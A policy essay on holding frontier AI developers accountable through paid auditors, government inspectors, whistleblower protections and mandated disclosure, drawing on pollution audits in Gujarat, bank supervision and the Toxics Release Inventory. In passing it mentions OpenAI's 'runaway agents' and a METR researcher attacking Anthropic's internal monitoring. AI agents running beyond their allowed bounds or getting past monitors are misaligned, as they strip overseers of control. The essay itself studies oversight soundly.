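Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. Repeat measurements found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit, a pattern that honest measurement error is unlikely to produce.

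Auditors working under the reform were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Many also worked outside the reform, and they reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, using the same instruments at both. Changing how auditors were paid and checked therefore made the same people more truthful, rather than simply removing the dishonest ones.

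The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest amount relative to the normal spread between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator tended to punish only extreme violations. Both groups faced the same legal limits and penalties, so the improvement came from better information reaching an agency that could act on it. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment more widely in 2015.

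The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without repeat measurements. The experiment also concerned a physical quantity that two people can measure independently, whereas two auditors reading an AI company's files might honestly disagree about whether it had kept a loosely worded promise.

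### Why it matters who pays

An auditor who discovers a violation can lose money by reporting it. Leaving conscience aside, a false report pays if:

profit from keeping the client > chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from one AI developer and expects to keep the contract for six more years if its reports are favourable. Favourable reports are then worth $3 million to the auditor. If a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered, getting caught would have to cost the auditor more than $60 million to make lying unprofitable. Repeating the checks on 20% of audits lowers this to $15 million. If an agency assigns next year's auditor by lot, a favourable report earns no extra business, and even a small penalty is enough to discourage lying.

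A bad audit can do enormous damage to the auditor's reputation. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had about 85,000 employees before the scandal and almost none a year later. The threat of such damage is a weaker deterrent when exposure is unlikely, or when the partner who signs the report will have retired before anyone finds the problem.

AI auditors may depend on their clients even more than accountants do. An accounting firm has thousands of clients and can survive losing one. There are only a few large frontier developers, so a specialist auditor might get most of its income from two or three of them, and a reputation for strictness could put it out of business.

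| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois Act | The developer | The developer | Nobody |
| New York's 2026 bill | The developer, from accredited firms only after 2028 | The developer | A state office, which can withdraw accreditation |
| US company accounts | Independent directors | The company | The oversight board |
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, though the false readings persisted |
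| Gujarat, reformed system | A random draw | A central pool | Engineers who repeat some measurements |

Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat reform with a small amendment. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the state will already collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of administering the Act. It could pay auditors from a similar fund. Assigning auditors purely at random would be harder, because few firms are qualified and some will have conflicts of interest. The agency could instead appoint an auditor to each developer for a single fixed term, perhaps three years. The auditor would have time to learn the developer's systems and, with no chance of renewal, would gain nothing by pleasing the developer.

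### Reviews of AI safety frameworks

By 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their safety frameworks. Homewood and colleagues describe how a company could arrange such a review. The reviewer could be an accounting firm, an organisation that tests models, a law firm, a security auditor or a combination. Evidence could range from published policies and organisation charts to staff interviews and the company's code.

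The reviewer also has to make the framework testable, for example by breaking it into a list of controls and checking each one. "We will secure our model weights" might become checks on who has access, how often the company reviews that access, and what happens to an employee's access on their last day. Writing the list also helps because someone has to settle what each promise means. A reviewer listing controls before the GPT-5.3-Codex release would have had to ask OpenAI what the disputed passage on safeguards meant, when the company did not yet know which reading would favor it.

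Homewood and colleagues describe audits at three levels of ambition. In the minimalist version, an accounting firm reads policies and organisation charts, and the company announces the review but does not publish the result. The more ambitious version adds a specialist testing organisation, interviews and internal records. The company publishes the overall result every year and delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. The comprehensive version also examines the technical systems and publishes a summary report.

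With a minimalist review, people outside the company would learn only that it had paid for one, which would be of little use to them. Illinois requires more disclosure, but unlike more ambitious versions of review, it does not make developers wait for a satisfactory result before they proceed.

Reviews may also help a company's own managers. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. But they warn that employees may also censor themselves because a reviewer might read what they write.

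"Audit" can mean any of these exercises, so readers need to know which one took place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can comment mainly on a particular system. At level 2, the auditor has more access to confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the organisation. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

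Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so no audit can yet rule out that the developer has deceived the auditor in some important way. Illinois's auditors must describe their methods, which will give expert readers some idea of how deeply they looked, but the Act sets no minimum level.

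The proposal also addresses audits going out of date, since a developer may release several models and change its safeguards many times between yearly audits. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding include the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and software would monitor fast-changing parts of the system between reviews.

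### Are there enough qualified auditors?

The trade association NetChoice (2026) told Illinois legislators that they were demanding audits from a profession that doesn't exist. The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist for frontier AI safety, and no organization certifies the auditors. CCIA and SIIA (2026), also technology trade groups, raised practical objections to a similar clause in a Massachusetts bill.

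Even supporters of the Illinois law accept part of this. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, observe that the large accounting firms can check a company against a written plan but would need to build expertise in frontier models. Specialist laboratories have that expertise, but they test models and seldom audit compliance. Many also have research relationships with developers, which Malackowski and Malackowski believe the Act forbids. That reading may be too strict, because the Act bans financial interests and doesn't mention research. The two authors also run an AI assurance company, so they stand to gain if the profession grows.

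They compare the present situation with 1933, when Congress required audits and a profession grew to meet the demand. The comparison makes Illinois's position look a little better than it is, because public accountants were already being licensed before 1933, in New York since 1896. When Sarbanes-Oxley added audits of internal controls, the new oversight board issued a standard for them before the first audits were due. No Illinois agency is responsible for writing a standard for AI audits, although the NYU centre suggests that the emergency management agency could publish non-binding guidance.

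The shortage of auditors is more serious for deeper audits. The NYU centre answers NetChoice that audits in Illinois need only check whether developers follow their own frameworks, and that auditors have until 2028 to prepare. An accounting firm working with a few AI specialists could probably establish whether a promised test took place and who approved the release. Some people can already examine the technical safeguards too, such as the METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. People who could reliably judge whether a framework is adequate would be much harder to find. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) described AI assessment as an unsolved technical and policy problem, and Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported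 that AI systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Whether auditors should need a licence

Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, large frontier developers would hire "independent verification organizations" to audit them, and the federal government would license and oversee these auditors. Virginia has ordered officials to study a similar system, according to DLA Piper.

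Anthropic circulated a different bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

If auditors must be licensed, the government can revoke the licence of one that approves a false report. Without licensing, that auditor may lose a lawsuit or some customers but can keep working, and developers can choose the most lenient firm on the market. Brundage and colleagues favour accreditation for this reason. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting oversight board, with standards that the government approves.

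Licensing auditors too early also has drawbacks. Officials would have to decide who is competent before anyone has carried out many audits, and they might favour large accounting firms with impressive paperwork over small laboratories that know how to attack a model. If only two or three firms obtained licences, developers might wait months for an audit, and the government would hesitate to punish a firm that it couldn't replace. New York's 2026 bill is a sensible compromise. Until the end of 2028, while the state wrote its accreditation rules, developers could choose any financially independent auditor. After that, they would have to use an accredited one.

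Gujarat's experience suggests that licences alone may not keep auditors honest. Auditors there already had certificates that the regulator could withdraw, but they still filed false reports. They reported more honestly once the plants stopped choosing and paying them and someone began repeating their measurements.

### Cost, secrets and false comfort

Homewood and colleagues expect audits to involve fees and take up the time of managers, lawyers and engineers. Some of these costs are no lower for smaller companies, which supports the New York coalition's complaint about barriers to new developers. The Illinois Act avoids most of this problem by requiring audits only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Even a $5 million audit, about twice the average cost of complying with section 404, would take 1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. NetChoice's warning about start-ups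 is therefore weak for this law. NetChoice is right that spending on audits leaves less for research, but the amounts are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

The risk to confidential information is more serious. An auditor may see unreleased models, security plans and training methods that would be valuable to a rival or a foreign government. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping sensitive files on their premises, recording what each auditor opens and splitting the work so that no one sees everything. Banks and cloud providers already use outside security reviewers on similar terms. An auditor may also find security weaknesses before a thief does.

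These precautions can protect a company's secrets but make the audit less useful if they stop auditors from taking notes, running tests or speaking to engineers alone. An agency could set the terms of access in advance, as New York's 2026 bill proposes, so that a developer can't tighten them after learning what the auditor wants to see. Government inspectors might examine material too sensitive to show any private firm.

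NetChoice's most worrying charge is that compulsory audits would become "theater", giving an appearance of accountability without the substance. Its example is a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, which no auditor could measure. The section that Illinois's auditors will check contains no such ban, so the example fails, but the danger remains, and finance provides a better example of it. In February 2023 KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean opinion on its accounts and internal controls, and two weeks later depositors rushed to withdraw their money and regulators closed the bank. KPMG's opinion concerned whether the accounts were fairly presented, but depositors who wanted to know whether the bank was safe could easily have taken it as assurance that it was.

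An AI developer could receive a similarly clean report for following a framework that permits a dangerous release. Illinois lets the developer write the public summary of the audit, so a developer found to be in substantial compliance with a weak framework can announce that it has passed an independent safety audit, as long as the wording is not materially false or misleading. The summary would be less misleading if the auditor had to write it, put the limits of the audit at the top and list the promises that were too vague to test.

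## Inspectors and whistleblowers

A private auditor relies on the AI developer it audits for both its fee and its access to files. Government inspectors and employees rely less on the company for information, because inspectors have a legal right to investigate and employees may have seen what happened themselves.

### Four powers of an inspector

Officials usually begin by demanding documents, such as the logs of a safety test. This takes little effort, but officials have to know what to ask for, and documents won't show them decisions that nobody wrote down. Interviews help with both problems. An engineer can tell them that the team dropped a test in March, or that the "weekly review" in the company's framework takes five minutes. Officials who can test the model themselves can also check a reported score. A visit lets them see how the company works day to day, and an unannounced visit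 gives the company no time to prepare.

American bank examiners have all four kinds of power. Federal law lets the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, its examiners work on the premises all year. A Senate inquiry into JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses counted about 65 at that bank. Examiners read internal reports, pull loan files and redo the bank's ratings of how likely borrowers are to repay. A bank can show them its lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold it from others, which removes one reason to resist.

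Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able, under the AI Act, to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models and to fine them for misleading answers. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the model's API or other means, including its source code. Evaluations are allowed when the documents are not enough to establish whether a provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk.

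The articles that grant these powers don't mention compulsory interviews or visits, both of which the Commission's competition officials can carry out. They can enter a company's offices unannounced, seal rooms overnight and ask staff to explain what they find. In 2008 the Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, so it is less clear that the Commission could insist on testing a model that the provider keeps inside the company.

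California's officials have fewer powers. The text of SB 53 in AGORA entitles them to receive certain documents, but doesn't let them enter a developer's offices, question its staff or test its models. The state's attorney general can subpoena records and testimony under older laws, but only as part of an investigation, so his office needs some reason to start one. Developers may also resist a demand, as he alleges OpenAI did when his office asked about its runaway agents.

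| Power | US bank examiners | European Commission, for general-purpose AI | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand documents | Any of the bank's records | Yes, with fines for misleading answers | The reports SB 53 requires; other records by subpoena in an investigation |
| Interview staff | Yes, under oath if necessary | Not mentioned in the articles on these powers | By subpoena in an investigation |
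| Test the product | Examiners re-rate the bank's loans | Yes, directly or through experts | No special access |
| Visit | All year at the largest banks | Not mentioned in the articles on these powers | No right under SB 53 |

New York and Illinois also rely mainly on the reports and ownership details that developers have to send them.

### Examiners inside the bank

California's AB 1, introduced in December 2026, would place state evaluators inside large AI developers, much as the OCC places examiners inside banks. Some evidence suggests that close supervision makes banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares banks of similar size across the Federal Reserve's 12 regional districts. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each district, so a bank can receive more attention than an equally large bank in a district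 with bigger ones. The banks that received more attention held safer loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

Examiners can work inside a bank for years and still miss a scandal. Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorized. A 2017 review by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) found that its examiners had known by January 2010 of 700 internal complaints about staff gaming the sales incentives. They asked the head of the retail business, who said the number was high because the bank encouraged people to complain. The examiners accepted this and did not look into the cause. The OCC fined the bank in 2016, after a newspaper investigation and a lawsuit by the city of Los Angeles.

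The examiners had all the legal power they needed, and employees had already supplied the evidence. Familiarity may have been part of the problem, since an examiner who spends years at one bank can come to see it as its managers do. The OCC limits this risk by reassigning the lead examiner of a large bank after five years. California could rotate its evaluators too, but only among a few frontier developers, each of which might also offer an evaluator a job.

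### The new offices

The OCC had about 3,500 employees in 2024 to supervise roughly a thousand banks. New York's new AI office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), got its first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company.

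DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November. A week later New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. The unit had an incoming leader and was still hiring. Large developers will pay assessments that fund the state's oversight, so it need not compete with schools and roads for state money. Banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in a similar way.

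In California, reports go to Cal OES, an agency that mainly handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods. The Institute for Law & AI argues that both Cal OES and the attorney general need access to specialists who can judge AI incidents. The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but it also handles research funding and help for businesses, and only some of its staff supervise frontier models.

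Money is only part of the difficulty, because governments recruit from the same small group of people as the developers. For example, since working on Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Cal OES, California's emergency services agency, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

Britain shows that a government can build expertise before it has legal powers. It gave its AI safety institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and the institute hired researchers who test frontier models before release. But developers gave the institute access voluntarily and could stop. New York has few people to enforce the legal duties it already has, so it might gain more from hiring ten good testers than from adding another reporting requirement.

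### More inspections or better-aimed ones

Gujarat, the Indian state where researchers changed how factories' auditors were paid, also provides evidence on how to use scarce inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 960 plants. The state regulator roughly doubled its inspections at half of them, chosen at random. Inspectors normally went where they expected trouble, but they could not choose where to make the extra visits.

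Plants that got the extra inspections received more warnings, but their compliance improved only slightly. The regulator reserved severe penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme polluters, and its inspectors already had a good idea of where those were. The random visits mostly caught plants that were a little over the limit. Using a statistical model of how the regulator and the plants respond to each other, the researchers estimated that inspections of plants chosen by officials cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but the experiment measured the weak effect of the extra visits directly.

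An AI office with a handful of developers doesn't have to agonize over which company to inspect. It has to decide where to look inside each one. Suppose developers use their internal models in 60 different projects, three of which are seriously unsafe, and the office can examine 12 projects a year. If it picks them at random, the number of unsafe projects it can expect to find is:

12 × 3/60 = 0.6

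If good information makes each inspection three times as likely to find an unsafe project, the office can expect to find 1.8 unsafe projects. To find as many by choosing projects at random, it would need to inspect 36, which would take three times the staff.

A new AI office would lack the knowledge that Gujarat's inspectors had gained from years of earlier visits. Its officials would be guessing at first, so they should make some random checks to find out what ordinary practice looks like. Random checks are also useful when the aim is to make everyone expect one, as with Gujarat's auditors, because choosing at random does that better than relying on an inspector's judgment.

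### Who uncovers fraud

A small office can target its inspections most quickly by hearing from someone inside the company. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that the companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, journalists 13%, industry-specific regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. These figures cover only frauds that someone discovered, so they don't show who might have caught the rest.

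In 82% of the cases where a whistleblowing employee's name became public, the employee lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties substantially changed. Dyck and colleagues were surprised that so many employees came forward.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 gives its widest protection to covered employees, who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report that the developer has broken the law's reporting rules, or that its work exposes the public to a catastrophic risk, as long as the danger is specific and substantial. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, so they keep their protection if they make an honest and sensible mistake.

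Under SB 53, the employee can report the problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix it. The developer may not punish the employee or enforce a contract that forbids such a report. The law doesn't explicitly protect someone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

Other employees have narrower protection under an older state law, which covers anyone who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or to a manager. SB 53 made that protection much more useful, because a developer that breaks its own safety framework now breaks the law, and any employee can report it. For example, if a company promised to test whether a model could help with biological weapons but skipped the test, an engineer on its billing team who learned of this would be protected in reporting it. If the company never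 promised the test and the model just looks dangerous, only a covered employee would be protected. A vague framework therefore weakens the whistleblower's position as well as the regulator's, since it is harder to have reasonable cause to believe that a company broke a vague promise.

Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This should make it harder for a middle manager to keep a warning from senior leaders.

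The channel may not keep employees anonymous, though. If only 30 people can use it and four of them knew about the problem, the company can quickly work out who wrote the report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the writer. It also found that employees need only act in good faith to use the channel, but must have "reasonable cause", a stricter standard, to claim protection if the company retaliates.

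Some evidence from other industries suggests that internal channels are worth having. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined records from a company that runs hotlines for more than a thousand American firms. Firms whose employees filed more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Well-run firms may attract more reports, so the hotlines may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a silent hotline as good news. Many complaints can also be a sign of trouble, as Wells Fargo's examiners might have concluded if they had read the 700 complaints in that case.

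An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can order temporary relief during the case, and must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak without it.

The state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, so the threat of a lawsuit matters more. Commentators disagree about how strong that threat is. The Institute for Law & AI believes that an employee who wins a lawsuit could receive damages, whereas Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the act's remedies are ambiguous and don't include compensatory or punitive damages.

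### Whether the definition is too narrow

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected contractors, board members and corporate officers too. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 limited the new protections to employees in safety roles, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies had worried about insiders revealing trade secrets, and that broader protection would have encouraged more people to abuse it. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, was disappointed by the change.

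Some of the criticism of SB 53's whistleblower protections goes too far. The act protects a covered employee who reports a danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and a risk exists before any harm occurs, so the newspaper's comparison of whistleblower laws is wrong to list reports made before harm as unprotected. The claim that most staff have no protection also leaves out the older law on reporting violations.

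The critics are right about contractors. Developers often hire them to attack a model's safeguards or evaluate its dangerous abilities, so they are among the first to see a problem. New York's general whistleblower law covers many independent contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the danger is not catastrophic. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also covers contractors and lets people go public in some emergencies.

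The threshold for a catastrophic risk is another weak point. Covered employees must have reason to think a danger is large enough to meet it, while aviation workers can report a cracked wing without estimating how many people it could kill. The definition also excludes some large risks, such as a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out. Covering any serious danger to the public would bring in more trivial complaints, but a small office could sort through them more easily than it could find the same problems itself.

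### Paying for information

Paying whistleblowers gives employees an incentive to speak, which protection from punishment alone does not. Since 2011 the SEC has paid people between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one person in 2023.

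Dyck and colleagues found signs that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. An older American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. The law covers much of health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though health care companies also differ from others in other ways.

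Rewards also attract many unhelpful tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and paid 47 awards. An office the size of DIGIT could not read that many, though an AI programme would have far fewer potential informants.

Copying the SEC's award percentages would give whistleblowers little incentive in California. The state can recover at most $1 million per violation of SB 53, so a 30% award would be $300,000. Senior AI researchers can own company shares worth many times that. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in 2024, told a Senate committee that departing staff had risked losing all their equity unless they agreed not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped that condition in May 2024, after it became public. A reward large enough to offset such losses would have to come from a separate fund or much larger fines.

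### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

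The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR. OpenAI also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

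Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company had justified her dismissal by accusing her of accessing an executive's email. She said it had allowed her to do so for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove the access when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

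In a joint letter published on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and said they feared the company might use the dismissals to justify restricting METR's access. Later that month, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

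Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the three shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A company has to be able to dismiss staff who mishandle secrets, including safety staff. But an unexplained dismissal can frighten colleagues even if it was justified, and Wang warned those who remained that they could be next.

Even if Korbak's account is correct, SB 53 might not have protected his conversations with METR. He probably counted as a covered employee, but METR is a private organisation, and the act protects only reports to the government or to certain people inside the company. He would have a stronger case if he had raised the same concerns with a manager and could show that this contributed to his dismissal. METR's staff have no protection under SB 53 because they don't work for the developer.

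California could close this gap by adding outside evaluators to the list of people employees can speak to without risking retaliation, at least when the developer has hired or invited those evaluators. The evaluators would still owe the company confidentiality, so its trade secrets would be no less safe. Without such a rule, a developer can invite an independent investigator and later punish its employees for speaking too frankly.

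## Who receives the reports and what they do with them

Auditors, inspectors and employees can reveal facts that a developer would rather keep private, but those facts change its conduct only if they reach someone who can use them. Consumers may avoid a restaurant with a C hygiene grade in its window, but few will choose a chatbot by reading its catastrophic risk assessment.

### How information enters a decision

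*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes disclosure as a cycle. A law makes a company release new information, and somebody reads it and acts differently, perhaps by choosing a different restaurant. The company notices, works out why and changes what it does, though the cycle can stop at any step.

Readers will use the information only if it helps them get something they want, reaches them when they are making a choice, and is easy to understand. The company's managers also have to notice, understand and care about the readers' reaction. Even then, people may respond in ways legislators didn't intend. American nutrition labels were supposed to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers used them to lose weight and bought food low in calories and high in saturated fat.

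Fung and colleagues rated eight American disclosure laws on how far they had changed behaviour in the intended direction.

| What the law makes public | Effectiveness | Who used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company accounts | High | Investors and their advisers |
| Hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants | High | Diners |
| Banks' mortgage lending by race and district | High | Advocacy groups and bank regulators |
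| Nutrition labels | Moderate | Mostly well-educated, health-conscious shoppers |
| Factories' toxic releases | Moderate | Mostly legislators and regulators |
| Chemical hazards at work | Moderate | Some employers, few workers |
| Hospital report cards | None | Few patients |
| Advance notice of plant closings | None | Few workers, most with little time or choice |

The rating for the Los Angeles grades now looks too generous. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that a salmonella outbreak in southern California shortly before the grades began had made the later improvement look larger than it was. They could detect no effect of the grades on illness.

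The mortgage law is the most useful comparison for AI because the people who read the banks' reports had some power over the banks. Regulators consider a bank's record of lending to poorer districts when the bank asks to merge with another. Advocacy groups could therefore use the published figures against a bank when it needed approval, and banks tended to improve their lending before they applied. American AI developers don't need the states' permission for anything comparable.

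*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013), by three of the same researchers, says governments should use something other than disclosure when experts have no agreed measure, when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when the agency in charge lacks the capacity to run the scheme. AI safety has no agreed measure, and New York's new office hired its first full-time employee only in September 2026. By these disclosure advocates' criteria, publishing reports is a weak way to control frontier AI unless something else backs it up.

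### The case that disclosure usually fails

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) reviewed studies of mandatory disclosure rules and concluded that the rules rarely lead people to make better decisions. They also found several hundred disclosure statutes in just three American states, on subjects ranging from payday loans to dog breeders.

They argue that the method is bound to fail because it needs too many people to do their part well. Legislators have to pick the right facts, companies have to gather and explain them, and readers have to notice, understand and use them. Suppose there are six such steps and each has an independent 70% chance of going well. The chance that they all do is:

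0.7^6 = 0.12

Readers are often the weakest part of a disclosure system. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Bubb, a law professor who reviewed the book, summarizes its psychological argument as being that most people don't like making decisions and don't want to make all the important ones in their lives with care. Disclosure can also do harm by taking the place of a better rule, since legislators can say they have dealt with the problem.

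The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objected that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations where disclosure often seems to work. They also define the disclosure they criticize quite narrowly, as standard information that a law forces on someone facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a patient deciding on surgery. An official who reads a developer's risk summary every quarter is in a different position, because reading it is the official's job, the subject becomes familiar, and the official can ask for help.

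If their theory holds for AI, the public will ignore transparency reports, developers will write them mainly to satisfy lawyers, and legislators will use them as an excuse to do nothing more. The last prediction already looks doubtful in California, where Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill with much tougher rules less than a year after SB 53 took effect. Under Fung and colleagues' theory, a report will change a developer's conduct only if some reader has both a reason to care about it and a way to make the developer care. Both theories can be tested against the long history of reporting on toxic chemicals.

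### The Toxics Release Inventory

Eight months after the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, a leak at another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that made manufacturers above a certain size report how many pounds of each listed chemical each factory released to air, water and land. Companies could estimate the amounts and did not have to install new instruments.

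Some companies reacted before the public had seen any national figures. In June 1988 the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992. Its managers knew what the figures would show and could guess how newspapers would report them.

The EPA published the first national data in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that 436 listed companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million each in market value on the day of publication, after allowing for movements in the wider market. The fall suggests that investors had not already known how much these companies polluted. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to reduce their reported releases more than their competitors did.

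Ordinary people made less use of the data. Fung and colleagues cite research that found no effect on house prices near the factories, and say that few people considered toxic releases when choosing a job or a home. Environmental regulators were much keener to use the data, because they had wanted stricter controls for more than a decade but lacked reliable figures to support their case. In 1990 Congress ordered the EPA to limit emissions of 189 toxic air pollutants.

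By 1999, manufacturers reported releasing almost half as much of the original chemicals as in 1988. It is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to publicity, because the 1990 law and some states' planning laws also encouraged cuts, or how much of it was real. Some factories had only changed how they estimated or classified their waste, and others had switched to chemicals that were not on the list and were not always safer.

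Journalists ranked the "worst polluters" by pounds released, which also gave managers a reason to cut the heaviest releases first rather than the most harmful. A factory that stops releasing 10,000 pounds of a mild solvent improves its total far more than one that stops releasing 100 pounds of a potent carcinogen, although the second cut may do more for its neighbours' health.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked the inventory in two ways. They first compared reported emissions with readings from the EPA's air monitors, and found that for some chemicals the large reductions that companies reported did not show up in the air. They then looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many large collections of natural measurements, small first digits are more common, a pattern known as Benford's law:

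share of numbers that start with digit d = log10(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the numbers should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who guess or invent numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not fit the expected pattern. This does not prove that anyone lied, because rounded estimates can also distort first digits. But together with the monitor readings, it is a good reason to doubt that releases of those chemicals fell as much as companies reported.

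The inventory fits Fung and colleagues' theory fairly well. The public mostly ignored it, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider would expect, but companies responded because investors, journalists and officials did read it. Journalists could also rank every factory in the country by a single number, an advantage that AI reports lack.

### Studies that isolate publication

The inventory began measuring releases and publishing them at about the same time, so the effect of measuring is hard to separate from the effect of publishing. Several later studies come closer to separating the two.

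In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress then required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their filings. The government's mine safety agency already posted the same records online, so the law mostly changed who was likely to see them. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Output per worker fell by about 0.9%, which suggests the mines changed how they worked. The citations are fairly good evidence because government inspectors issued them.

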